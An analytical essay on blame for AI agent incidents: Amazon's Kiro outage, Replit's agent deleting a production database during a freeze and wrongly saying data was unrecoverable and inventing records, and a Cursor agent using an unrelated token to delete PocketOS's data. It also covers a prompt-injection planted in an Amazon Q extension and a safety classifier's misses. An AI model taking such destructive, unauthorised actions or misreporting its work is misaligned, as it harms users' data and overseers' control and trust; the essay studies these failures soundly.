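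Accounts of the Kiro outage also each singled out one cause, but they chose different ones. The Financial Times opened its story by attributing outages to "errors involving" Amazon's own AI tools. Amazon blamed the access role. TechTarget put a "common AI coding review gap" in its headline and cited a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In that survey, 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. The survey concerned code, whereas Kiro reportedly acted directly on a live system, but the complaint in both cases is that people did not check the AI's work first.

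Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people tend to pick out as the cause whatever departed from a norm. Norms, in their account, include what usually happens, what people ought to do, and how a machine or organisation is supposed to work. In one experiment they describe, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen for an important message. Both acts were necessary for the problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the statement that the professor caused the problem an average of 5.2. Participants who were asked about the assistant gave an average of 2.8.

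To test whether participants were simply blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe used a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. A wire can't be morally at fault, yet participants still rated the red wire higher than the black one as the cause, 4.9 to 2.7. The study had 3,422 participants, and the professional philosophers among them showed the same pattern.

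By saying "broader permissions than expected", Amazon presents the role as the abnormal condition, and therefore as the cause. But the other two conditions also departed from a norm, at least as the newspaper's sources described them.

| Condition | Who singled it out | What would have been normal | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion | Financial Times | A repair that kept the live environment running | Kiro's developers, and the engineer through instructions |
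| The role permitted it | Amazon | Narrower permissions | Whoever configured the role |
| No second person reviewed it | TechTarget | A colleague's approval | Managers who set the approval rules |

Which cause stands out also depends on what a speaker takes for granted, so two people can agree on every fact about the outage and still pick different causes. A security engineer who assumes that any agent will sometimes do something drastic treats the agent's choice as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire, and sees the broad role as the cause. Someone who knows how often developers let agents use powerful credentials may consider the broad role ordinary and see the deletion as the cause.

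Philosophers disagree about how closely causation is tied to norms. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that norms influence people's judgments about causes but argues that causation itself need not involve norms. *Two types of typicality* reports studies of the pen case that challenge the role of what usually happens in these judgments, and proposes that ordinary talk of causes is even less purely descriptive than most researchers had assumed. On McDonald's view, Kiro's choice either contributed to the outage or did not, regardless of what anyone expected of it. If the rival view is right, a company that calls user error "the cause" is saying something close to "the user is responsible", and readers are right to understand it that way.

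### Whether an agent's choice can break the chain

Legal writers choose among necessary conditions in another way, giving weight to the order of events. In *Causation in the Law*, H.L.A. Hart and Honoré argued that courts rely on the distinctions people make in everyday judgments about causes, as Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*. Under one of these distinctions, a later, deliberate act can break the causal chain between an earlier mistake and the harm.

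Honoré's encyclopedia entry gives an example. Someone wrongfully blocks a path, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. But if a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in, it is natural to attribute the injury to the passer-by.

Making a role too broad is like blocking the path, because it creates a danger that later events may turn into harm. If Kiro's choice was like the passer-by's, it broke the causal chain from the role and is itself the cause, which would be the worst result for Amazon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions a later actor must meet to break the chain, and Kiro can be checked against them.

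| Requirement for the later actor | Kiro's reported deletion |
|---|---|
| Acts after the earlier person | Met: the role was already too broad |
| Contributes significantly to the harm | Met |
| Has a motive that the earlier person did not supply | Met for whoever configured the role, but not for the engineer who set the task |
| Is highly culpable, usually by intending the harm | Not met: nobody has suggested that Kiro meant to interrupt the service |
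| Acts by will, not by reflex or in sleep | Unclear for a language model |
| Acts free of threats, necessity and legal duty | No sign of any of these, though the idea hardly fits software |
| Is a responsible agent, so not a small child, for example | Not met: the law holds only people and bodies such as companies responsible |

Kiro fails the test whether or not software has a will. A human colleague who deleted the environment in the honest belief that this was the best repair would also fail it, because carelessness alone does not break the chain of causation. For the same reason, the engineer's decision to start Kiro with that role would not clear whoever made the role too broad, unless the engineer was at least reckless.

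Amazon is therefore right that the access mistake still matters despite Kiro's choice. But that choice can also be a cause of the outage. Honoré notes that the law treats animals, vehicles and fire as capable of causing damage, even though it can't hold them responsible. If a careless camper leaves a fire burning and it destroys a barn, both the camper and the fire caused the loss.

### Whether any tool could have done it

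Gizmodo responded to Amazon's point about other tools by saying that a person could have made the same error but, in this case, did not. That is a fair answer to the claim that AI had no part in the outage, but it does not address Amazon's more interesting suggestion that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

Honoré discusses a theory of causation that can make sense of this suggestion. The physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed in 1886 that something counts as the cause of an outcome only if it made that outcome substantially more probable. Suppose someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who then takes a later flight that crashes. Without the delay, the passenger would have lived. But as far as anyone could tell, the later flight was no more dangerous than the earlier one, so under von Kries's theory the delay was not the cause of death. If Kiro was no more likely to delete a live environment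 than a person or a script with the same role, its presence was a coincidence in the same sense.

So the second step of Amazon's argument has to show that other tools were about as likely to delete the environment, not just that they "could" have. A conventional script written to restart a stalled service contains no deletion command, so unless it has a bug it will only restart the service, even if its role permits deleting everything in the account. An agent with the same role and the instruction "fix the stalled service" may choose a deletion that nobody requested, so it is more likely than the script to use its permissions destructively.

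A person falls somewhere in between. An engineer can also choose a drastic repair, but usually knows which system customers depend on and may hesitate before deleting it. People also make slips that an agent would not, such as typing a command into the wrong window.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection of scripts, a group of engineers and an agent each carry out 10,000 repairs with the same broad role. The scripts wrongly delete one live environment, the engineers two and the agent 20. A narrower role would have prevented all 23 deletions, so Amazon would be right to narrow it. But all three had the same role, so it cannot explain why the agent deleted ten times as many environments as the engineers. If the engineers had also deleted 20, it would be reasonable to call the agent's involvement in any one of those outages a "coincidence".

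Nobody has published the real numbers. The claim of coincidence could be correct, but Amazon has only shown that it is possible.

AWS's later products suggest that the company sees a difference between agents and other tools. In December 2026 it previewed Greenlight, which turns a customer's written rules into checks that an agent cannot skip, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Its basic rules are meant to prevent agents from sharing data or gaining extra permissions, among other things. A separate product for agents makes most sense if agents need restraints that ordinary scripts do not. This evidence is indirect, since AWS also earns money by reassuring nervous customers.

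### The best case for naming the permissions

Amazon's position is stronger as practical advice than as an account of everything that caused the outage. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people single out causes because this directs their attention to what they should change. A student who failed a test could truthfully say she would have avoided an F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to think about how much she drank the night before.

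Changing permissions is a very good step for a company that uses agents. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never issue a delete command, but a role without permission to delete an environment blocks the request whatever its cause, be it an agent's poor judgment, a typing error or stolen credentials. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare software company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not" such access should require peer review.

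An earlier incident also involved excessive permissions. In 2025, someone planted malicious instructions in an extension for Amazon Q, the company's other coding assistant. AWS attributed this to an "inappropriately scoped" access token, a digital key that permitted more than it should have. A narrower key might have stopped the instructions before they reached the assistant. KBY Technologies similarly argues that, in AWS's newer products, giving an agent its own identity helps little if the role behind it still grants broad permissions.

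Narrow permissions may also be less of a burden than engineers fear. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Kiro's own team uses to investigate alarms. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent had a diagnosis ready in less than 14 minutes, leaving the engineer on duty to decide what to do. The agent only reads data in 96.9 percent of its tool calls, and the team can put a check in front of the rest, or 31 calls in every 1,000. The share of risky calls would probably be higher for an agent that carries out repairs, as Kiro reportedly did in December, because it has to make more changes than one that only investigates.

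This approach has limits, because some jobs require deleting and rebuilding an environment, and a role that permits a proper deletion may also permit a mistaken one. A customer still has reason to concentrate on permissions, since it controls them and does not control the model. Amazon built Kiro, configured the role and set the approval rules, so it could have changed any of the three conditions. The advice to fix what one can control therefore gives Amazon no reason to leave the agent out.

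Amazon could have made its practical point without denying that AI was at fault. If the sources are right, it could have said that Kiro deleted a live environment because a role was too broad, and that customers should check their own roles. That warning would have been more useful than "not AI", though less attractive to a company selling the agent.

### "Human error" as the start of an inquiry

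Amazon's public explanation went no further than "user error", though AWS's own guidance advises looking deeper. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists common mistakes in reviewing an incident, including identifying only human error without providing training or automation that could prevent it, and finding some contributing factors without looking any deeper. Amazon avoided the first mistake by introducing training and peer review, and its unpublished review may have avoided the second.

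The five whys can make an outage look as if it had a single root. If the first answer is "the role was too broad", every later question will be about the role, and nobody will ask why the agent chose deletion. Two senior AWS engineers recommended a remedy in a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, which is to treat the whys as a tree instead of a chain. For the reported Kiro outage, the tree would have at least three branches:

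- Why did Kiro choose deletion? Perhaps the task was vague, nothing marked the environment as live, or the model tends to rebuild what it could repair.
- Why did the role permit it? Perhaps an administrator copied an old policy, or the engineer had no narrower role available.
- Why did no second person review it? Perhaps the rule had an exception, or the rule did not cover commands sent by an agent.

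"User error" might fairly describe something on the second branch, but it would leave the questions on the other two unanswered.

Hochstein, who surveyed the November outages, thinks even the name "Correction of Error" misleads reviewers. In a passage quoted in Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026), he objects that the name implies incidents result from errors, so a review only has to find and fix the errors. But systems that are running well are also full of defects, and a defect that was there for months without doing harm cannot by itself explain why the system failed on a particular day.

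He continues the argument in Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), writing that people who look for errors will miss unexpected interactions because these "aren't 'errors'". The reported Kiro outage fits this argument well. An agent that readily rebuilds environments saves time in testing, a careful engineer may hold a broad role for years without doing harm, and skipping a review speeds up small repairs. The outage came from the combination of all three. If the role had been too broad for months, it can't by itself explain why the outage happened in December.

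A role with far more access than its users need is a mistake by any ordinary standard of security, and correcting it would have prevented this outage. Hochstein's argument is a reason to keep looking for other causes after finding such a mistake, but the mistake still needs to be corrected.

Publicly citing "user error" also fits badly with AWS's policy of blameless reviews. Amazon did not name the engineer and was replying to a newspaper, not conducting a review, but colleagues probably know who it was. An engineer who sees the company attribute an outage to user error may be less forthcoming after the next one, when investigators need to know exactly what the engineer asked the agent to do.

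### What the later peer review concedes

If the broad role had been the only cause, narrowing it would have been enough. Amazon also introduced peer review, which suggests that it saw the missing review as part of the cause. This weakens the claim that the access setting alone explains the outage.

If colleagues now approve production access rather than each command, the review is a kind of access control, and Amazon could answer that it remedies the broad role.

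A company can admit that a missing safeguard was one cause of an outage without admitting fault. A family that installs an alarm after a burglary accepts that an alarm might have stopped the burglar, but it did nothing wrong by not having one. If the public treated every new safeguard as an admission of fault, companies would also have a reason to delay safeguards or keep quiet about them.

The comparison with the family holds only if Amazon had no such rule before. If AWS normally required a second person's approval, as the Financial Times reported, Amazon already had the safeguard but did not use it for these changes. It would then have to explain why, and whether anyone had decided that an agent could do without it.

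## Whether granting access makes a person responsible for what the agent does

By calling the Kiro outage a "user access control issue", Amazon suggested that whoever lets an agent use a role is responsible for what the agent does with it. Two other incidents are better tests of this idea because the people involved have said more about what happened. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database although he had reportedly forbidden changes. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted production data with a credential that nobody had given it for the task. The question in all three cases is who deserves blame, which is separate from the rules courts use to decide who must pay.

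### What a key opens and what its owner agreed to

An agent's permissions are like a house-sitter's key, and its authority is like what the owners have agreed to let her do. The owners go on holiday and give her a key that opens every room. They expect her to water the plants, and they would want her to call a plumber if a pipe burst. They have not agreed to let her knock down the kitchen wall, although the key gets her into the kitchen and nobody told her not to.

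Whether Kiro had authority to delete the environment likewise depends on what the engineer asked it to do. No published account says that the engineer told Kiro to leave the environment alone, but that doesn't mean Kiro had permission to delete it.

Authority is also harder to check than permissions. AWS can look up whether a role may delete a database, but no policy file specifies whether "fix the slow order page" includes replacing a database. A house-sitter fills such gaps with common sense and some concern for how the owners will react. An operator who types a short instruction relies on the model to fill the gaps as well as a house-sitter would.

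### Replit: changes the user had forbidden

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by describing to Replit's agent what he wanted. The project's instructions told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. During a freeze on all changes, the agent ran a database command anyway and deleted the production records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies.

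On X, Lemkin asked how anyone could use the tool in production if it ignored all orders. His company, SaaStr, later gave a less one-sided account, calling the agent's direct access to the production database the biggest problem. It asked "Our fault?" and answered that the team had never imagined Replit would use a single database for everything.

Replit did not blame Lemkin. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025), and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he also said the agent had lacked the proper internal documents. The missing documents might explain why the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but not why it ran the command. Lemkin did recover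 the data, and he described the app as a demo.

The evidence for the prohibition comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's output, though Masad also acknowledged complaints about the freeze. Lemkin's much-quoted statement that he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters may not concern the deletion. SaaStr connects it to code changes during freezes, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports it just after describing a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 invented people.

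### PocketOS: a token meant for something else

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of that software at Railway, a cloud provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It looked for an API token, a digital key for sending requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the production database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

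Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed. He blames Railway for giving the token such broad permissions, for deleting a volume without asking for confirmation, and for keeping backups in the same volume as the data. He lists no mistake by PocketOS itself.

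Crane also treats the agent's written "confession" as proof that it broke its safety rules. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but readers can compare the rule it quoted with what it did. That rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It did not cover deleting a Railway volume, which is not a git command. Crane's complaint does not depend on the rule, though, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and repairing a test copy does not include deleting live data.

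In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway that the system had honoured an authenticated request, as it would have done for a script. The token had the widest access Railway offers. Narrower kinds existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the right choice was not obvious when creating a token and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Railway's website also gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while a deletion requested with a token took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both and recovered all of PocketOS's data. Tom's Hardware reasonably reads the post as an admission of some culpability.

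The two sides disagree about whether Crane could have limited the token. He says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single project or a single environment within it, so Crane seems to be wrong about environments. He may be right about actions, because no token on Abdelwahab's list is limited to managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for the production environment alone would probably still have let the agent delete the production volume.

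Replit and Railway both accepted some blame, whereas Amazon blamed the user. One reason may be commercial. At Replit and Railway, the user was a paying customer, and other customers were watching how the company treated him. At Amazon, the user was an employee, and the customers were people who might buy Kiro. Apologizing can therefore serve a company's interests as much as denying blame.

### The argument from access

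The claim that an operator answers for an agent's use of access is too strong if it rests on the handover alone. It would make the house's owners responsible for the wall merely because they lent someone a key. A more careful version has four premises:

1. The operator chose to give the agent the access.
2. The operator knew, or could easily have found out, how much the access allowed.
3. The operator could have foreseen that the agent might use it to do harm.
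4. The operator could have given narrower access that was enough for the task.
5. The operator is therefore responsible for the harm, though others may be responsible too.

| Premise | Kiro | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Engineers let Kiro make changes; who chose the role is unknown | Lemkin chose the service, and Replit connected the database (SaaStr) | No, the agent found the token (Crane) |
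| Extent known | Unclear who expected narrower permissions | No (SaaStr) | No (Crane) |
| Harm foreseeable | "Entirely", according to a senior AWS employee (Engadget) | Partly, since the agent had already faked data (The Register) | In general, but not in detail |
| Narrower access available | Unknown | Not within Replit's set-up at the time (heise online) | By environment, but apparently not by action (Abdelwahab) |

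Whether PocketOS gave the agent the token depends on what counts as giving. If the house-sitter finds a car key in a drawer and drives off, the owners have not lent her the car. But PocketOS let an agent that runs commands read its files, and such an agent can use any working credential it finds in them. An operator who understands this should treat every readable credential as part of the agent's permissions. PocketOS can reasonably deny authorising the deletion on the grounds that it never gave the agent the token, but that is a poor defence against the charge that it left the token within reach.

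Not knowing the extent of the access excuses an operator only if the ignorance was reasonable. Lemkin has a strong excuse because Replit advertised itself as the safest place to build software this way, and promoted its service with the story of a manager who had no coding skills. Someone who buys a service that promises to handle the technical details is hardly careless for missing one. Crane runs a software company, so his customers could expect more of him. He intended the token for managing web addresses, but he could have asked Railway what else it allowed. Still, most people would not guess that such a token could also destroy a database.

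Foreseeability depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Nobody could have predicted that Cursor's agent would search an unrelated file, find a domain token and delete a production volume. It was much easier to predict that an agent with access to powerful credentials would eventually use one destructively. An operator needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, because keeping powerful credentials away from the agent protects against every version of it.

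This kind of harm also became easier to foresee over time. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, few people outside the industry had heard of such accidents. A few days later he warned publicly that an agent is certain to touch any data it can reach, as heise online reports. Amazon's engineer had that warning five months before the Kiro outage. By April 2026, Crane could also have read about Kiro. He lists earlier failures of Cursor, including one in December 2025 in which an agent ran commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The list supports his complaint against Cursor, but it also shows that customers had some warning, though Crane may have found these cases only after his own.

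An operator and a toolmaker can also foresee very different things, even if they know the same risk. Suppose an agent with a broad role does something destructive in one session out of 5,000. An engineer who runs 1,000 sessions a year has about an 18 percent chance of at least one such accident that year:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.18

Most engineers would go several years without seeing an accident, and might reasonably believe their agent was safe. A toolmaker whose customers run a million sessions a day should expect 200 accidents daily, even though it cannot predict which customers will have them.

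The last premise requires that the operator could have granted narrower access. Lemkin could not, because Replit kept live and test data together. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database while the published app uses the production one. This suggests that Replit could have separated the data earlier, but Lemkin could not have done so himself inside Replit. Crane had an option that did not depend on Railway's list of tokens. He could have kept the domain token somewhere the agent could not read, such as a password manager, and taken it out when he needed to change a domain.

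### The confused deputy

The difference between permissions and authority is older than coding agents. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The accident involved a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into a form a computer can run.

Customers using the compiler could name a file to receive extra output for finding bugs. The compiler also kept statistics for Tymshare in its own folder, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same folder. One customer named the billing file as the place for the extra output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the billing information was lost.

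University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, point out that the access check succeeded. The compiler ran on behalf of both Tymshare and the customer, with permissions from each, and used Tymshare's permission to carry out the customer's request. The operating system could not detect this because it checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that legitimately holds a permission but uses it for a purpose for which nobody granted it.

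Hardy found no obvious culprit. The part of the compiler that wrote the output did its job. The compiler's programmers could not have told it to avoid the billing folder, because the folder's name did not exist when they wrote the code. Hardy concluded that the fault lay in keeping permissions separate from requests. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

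Kiro resembles the compiler in that AWS checked whether the role was allowed to delete the environment, but not whether the deletion served the job the engineer had in mind. But nobody has suggested that an outsider used Kiro to get around a restriction. The malicious instructions that someone planted in the Amazon Q extension in 2025 are a closer match, because they were meant to make an assistant use other people's permissions for an outsider's purposes.

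The PocketOS agent fits the description less well because it did not legitimately hold the token it used. PocketOS had not given it the token for any purpose, whereas Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to the folder. But both accidents happened because a system treated a valid credential as enough proof that someone wanted the action.

Hardy's remedy would also make it easier to assign responsibility. If an agent could use only what its operator handed over for a particular task, handing over the production database would be a clear decision by the operator. When an agent instead picks up a broad role from a laptop, an investigator can infer almost nothing from the grant about what the operator intended. Railway now offers something closer to Hardy's idea. According to Abdelwahab, a customer can connect an agent through a browser, choose which projects it may reach and give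 it only short-lived tokens.

### Instrument, employee or contractor

People often compare an agent to something more familiar, and the comparison can decide whom they blame. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. On this view, the agent is an instrument, like a hammer, and the operator is responsible for everything it does.

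The comparison works when the operator determines the result. If Maria tells the agent to run one exact command and it does, she is as responsible as if she had typed it. The comparison works badly when she sets only a goal, because the agent might respond to "fix the slow order page" with a restart one day and a deletion the next. The comparison would also make Lemkin as responsible as someone who had deliberately deleted the database, even though he had forbidden any change.

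When an agent meets an obstacle and finds another way to finish the job, it is doing what people buy it for, whether it produces a clever repair or deletes a database. Supporters of the instrument model can reply that tools sometimes fail, and that a driver is not to blame when well-maintained brakes give out. But unlike the agent's workaround, a brake failure is a departure from how the car normally works.

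A second model treats the agent as an employee. An employer answers for what an employee does in the course of the work, even if it is done badly, but not for what the employee does on a private errand. The employer may still be responsible if the employee uses a forbidden method. For example, a delivery driver who speeds against orders is still doing the company's work. On this model, the engineer's side would answer for Kiro's deletion, since it was reportedly a means of fixing the assigned problem. Lemkin would keep some responsibility despite his ban.

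The limit that protects an employer when an employee is on a private errand hardly ever protects an agent's principal, because an agent has no private errands. Almost anything it does can count as a step towards the task, including searching unrelated files for a token. The employee model therefore tends to give the same result as the instrument model. The employee model also depends on the worker being able to learn from a reprimand and having something to lose. An agent that apologises in one session may repeat the action in the next unless someone changes its instructions or permissions.

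The employee model also makes the shop the principal, rather than Maria. She works for the shop and the agent does the shop's work, so the shop is the agent's employer and Maria is more like a colleague who passed on an assignment. Using this model to hold an engineer responsible for everything an agent does mistakenly treats the engineer as the employer.

The third model compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires an electrician must choose a competent one and step in at obvious signs of danger, but is not responsible for how the electrician joins the wires. Crane makes a similar defense. He stresses that PocketOS used the most capable model available, in a widely marketed tool, with explicit safety rules. If those claims are true, he chose carefully.

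But a contractor normally arrives with tools, qualifications and a reputation, and takes on the responsibility that the customer gives up. A coding agent works with the operator's credentials and cannot take responsibility for anything. The toolmaker could take it on, but Cursor's makers did not set the task or leave the token in the file. The duty to supervise is also hard to fulfil when a deletion takes nine seconds. An operator can stop such a command only by requiring approval beforehand or by denying the agent the necessary permission.

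The contractor model is still the best of the three for an operator who sets a goal and leaves the means to the agent, provided that it makes the operator responsible for deciding what the agent can access as well as for choosing a good agent. A homeowner who also gives an electrician the keys to the neighbours' houses cannot answer a complaint by pointing to the electrician's good references. For the company that profits from the work, the employee model is more suitable, because the company decides which jobs to give to agents and on what terms.

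### Who used the role and who configured it

In the shop, Maria started the agent, but an administrator, Daniel, wrote the policies for the shop-maintainer role. Their manager, Priya, decided that engineers could run agents with their own roles. All three decisions helped give the agent access to the order database, and Maria may have known the least about the danger.

Suppose that 40 engineers use Daniel's role and each runs 1,000 sessions a year, with the same risk of one accident in 5,000 sessions. Maria faces an 18 percent chance of an accident in a year, while Daniel should expect eight accidents among all 40 engineers. An accident is unlikely for any one engineer but is a predictable result of the role's design, so the person who configures a role for many people has more reason to examine it than any one user does.

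Daniel may have a defence too. He may have written the policies years before anyone used an agent, when the only people with the role were engineers who knew which database was live. The role was reasonable then but became dangerous when Priya allowed agents to use it, and she was the one with a reason to ask Daniel to check it again.

In the Replit case, the toolmaker had decided that the agent could reach live data. At PocketOS, Crane created the token, but Railway had designed the options he chose from. If a company makes the broadest option the easiest to choose, telling customers that they chose the access is a weak reply. Railway did not rely on that reply and promised to review how it presents the options.

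Amazon has not said who configured the engineer's role, so the "user error" behind the Kiro outage may have been an administrator's mistake rather than the engineer's.

### Facts that change the operator's responsibility

Maria's responsibility depends mostly on what she knew about the role and what she could have used instead. If she knew it could delete live databases and had a read-only role available for the same job, she took a needless risk with other people's orders. If Daniel had assured her that the role covered only test copies, she acted reasonably and he has to explain the mistake. If she knew of the danger but had no narrower role, she could still have asked for one or done the work by hand. How much blame she deserves then depends on how urgent the job was and whether the shop would have let her wait.

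An instruction not to change anything counts in an operator's favour only while the operator has reason to rely on it. Before the deletion, Lemkin had caught the agent covering up faults with invented data. That was a reason to doubt the agent, but not a clear sign that it would ignore a freeze. By 20 July he had written that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. Seconds later, by his account, the agent broke the freeze again. If it had destroyed live data after that, he could no longer have said that he trusted the instruction. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone. Crane reached the same conclusion about Cursor's written rules, and it also applies to the rules in his own project.

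The operator's responsibility also grows with what other people stand to lose. Lemkin was experimenting with a demo app. Crane's customers were rental companies, and on the Saturday after the deletion, people came to collect cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane's newest usable backup outside Railway's systems was three months old. He can fairly complain that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, but his customers had a contract with PocketOS, and PocketOS could have kept a recent copy somewhere else.

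Giving an agent a vague or sweeping task also makes the operator more responsible. "Do whatever it takes to get this working" gives an agent more authority than "change this one setting", so an operator who writes it has less reason to complain about a drastic repair. In Kiro's case, how the task was worded and what the engineer knew about the role are not public. The engineer would deserve much of the blame if they knew how broad the role was and told Kiro to do whatever it took, but very little if they asked for a small fix using a role that someone else had made too broad without telling them.

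## When a human approved the action

An engineer who asked Kiro for a small fix would look much worse if Kiro had first displayed the delete command and the engineer had approved it. Many people would say that the approval settles the question of blame, and they would be right if the engineer really made a decision about the deletion, because the engineer saw it coming and could have stopped it. However, studies from 2026 suggest that people who answer a coding agent's prompts often don't make such a decision.

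### What an approver needs

Approving an action can make one person responsible without relieving the others of responsibility. A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks the surgeon explained, but the surgeon is still responsible for leaving a sponge inside. Likewise, if Maria approves the deletion of the shop's order database, Daniel still has to explain why the role he configured allowed it.

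How much blame Maria deserves for approving the action depends partly on whether she understood it. Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. If Maria approves "python3 cleanup.py" and the file contains the deletion, she can truthfully say that the prompt didn't show it. This only partly excuses her, because she could have opened the file, but few people would do that before every routine command.

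An approver also needs time to review and test the change. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41 percent of developers reported that, about half the time or more, they felt pressure to review code faster. Even an approver who understands a change can lack the time to test it, as may have happened with some of the urgent patches of November 2026.

Maria must also be able to refuse without suffering for it. An agent can't punish her, but refusing may leave her with an unfinished task and the same deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who found that constant clicking "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

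Finally, the approver needs some reason to think that "no" might be the right answer. The prompt could be that reason if prompts were rare, but it is a weak signal when the agent asks the same way before running a test as before deleting a database.

A law or a company rule can require a human to be present, but it can't supply these conditions. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires, among other things, adequate knowledge of what a system can and cannot do, and sufficient observation.

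### From informed approval to none

Suppose the approval prompt states that the command will permanently delete the live order database, and Maria has time to think and is free to refuse. If she says yes, her approval is informed and she deserves much of the blame, even though the agent proposed the deletion.

Routine approval is approval given out of habit. If Maria accepts her ninetieth prompt of the day without reading it, and that prompt authorizes a deletion, she has chosen to accept prompts without reading them, but she has not decided to delete anything. She may have been careless, depending on how reasonable it was to expect her to read all ninety.

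With blanket approval, the human decides even earlier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which allows nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The person who writes such a rule is responsible for how broad it is. Someone who allowed only the command that runs the tests has a much better excuse than someone who allowed any Python program.

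An operator who gives blanket approval may still be paying attention. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the use of automatic approval rose from 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among experienced ones, and the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may be supervising the agent instead of approving each action, although supervision would have come too late to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

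In other cases no human approves the action. Lemkin had forbidden changes, and Crane never saw a request to delete his data, so neither became responsible by approving it. Nor does a human approve each command in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier model approves or blocks actions. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026. The operator has accepted this arrangement, perhaps only by leaving a setting unchanged, but has not approved any particular command. If the classifier lets a destructive command through, part of the blame shifts to the toolmaker because its product allowed the command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so an operator who ignores this advice has less reason to complain.

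*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. People assigning blame after an outage can make the same mistake if they treat Maria's original instruction, or her yes to an earlier command, as approval of everything that followed.

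### What users accept and what they miss

Until August, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file write and shell command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative". Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97 percent in its August figures. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if 999 in 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will accept 99.9 percent. The rise could come from better models or a different mix of users.

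Anthropic contrasts these figures with the 39 percent rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval, and sees the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, but a user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, whereas few people have a preference about whether to run a test.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

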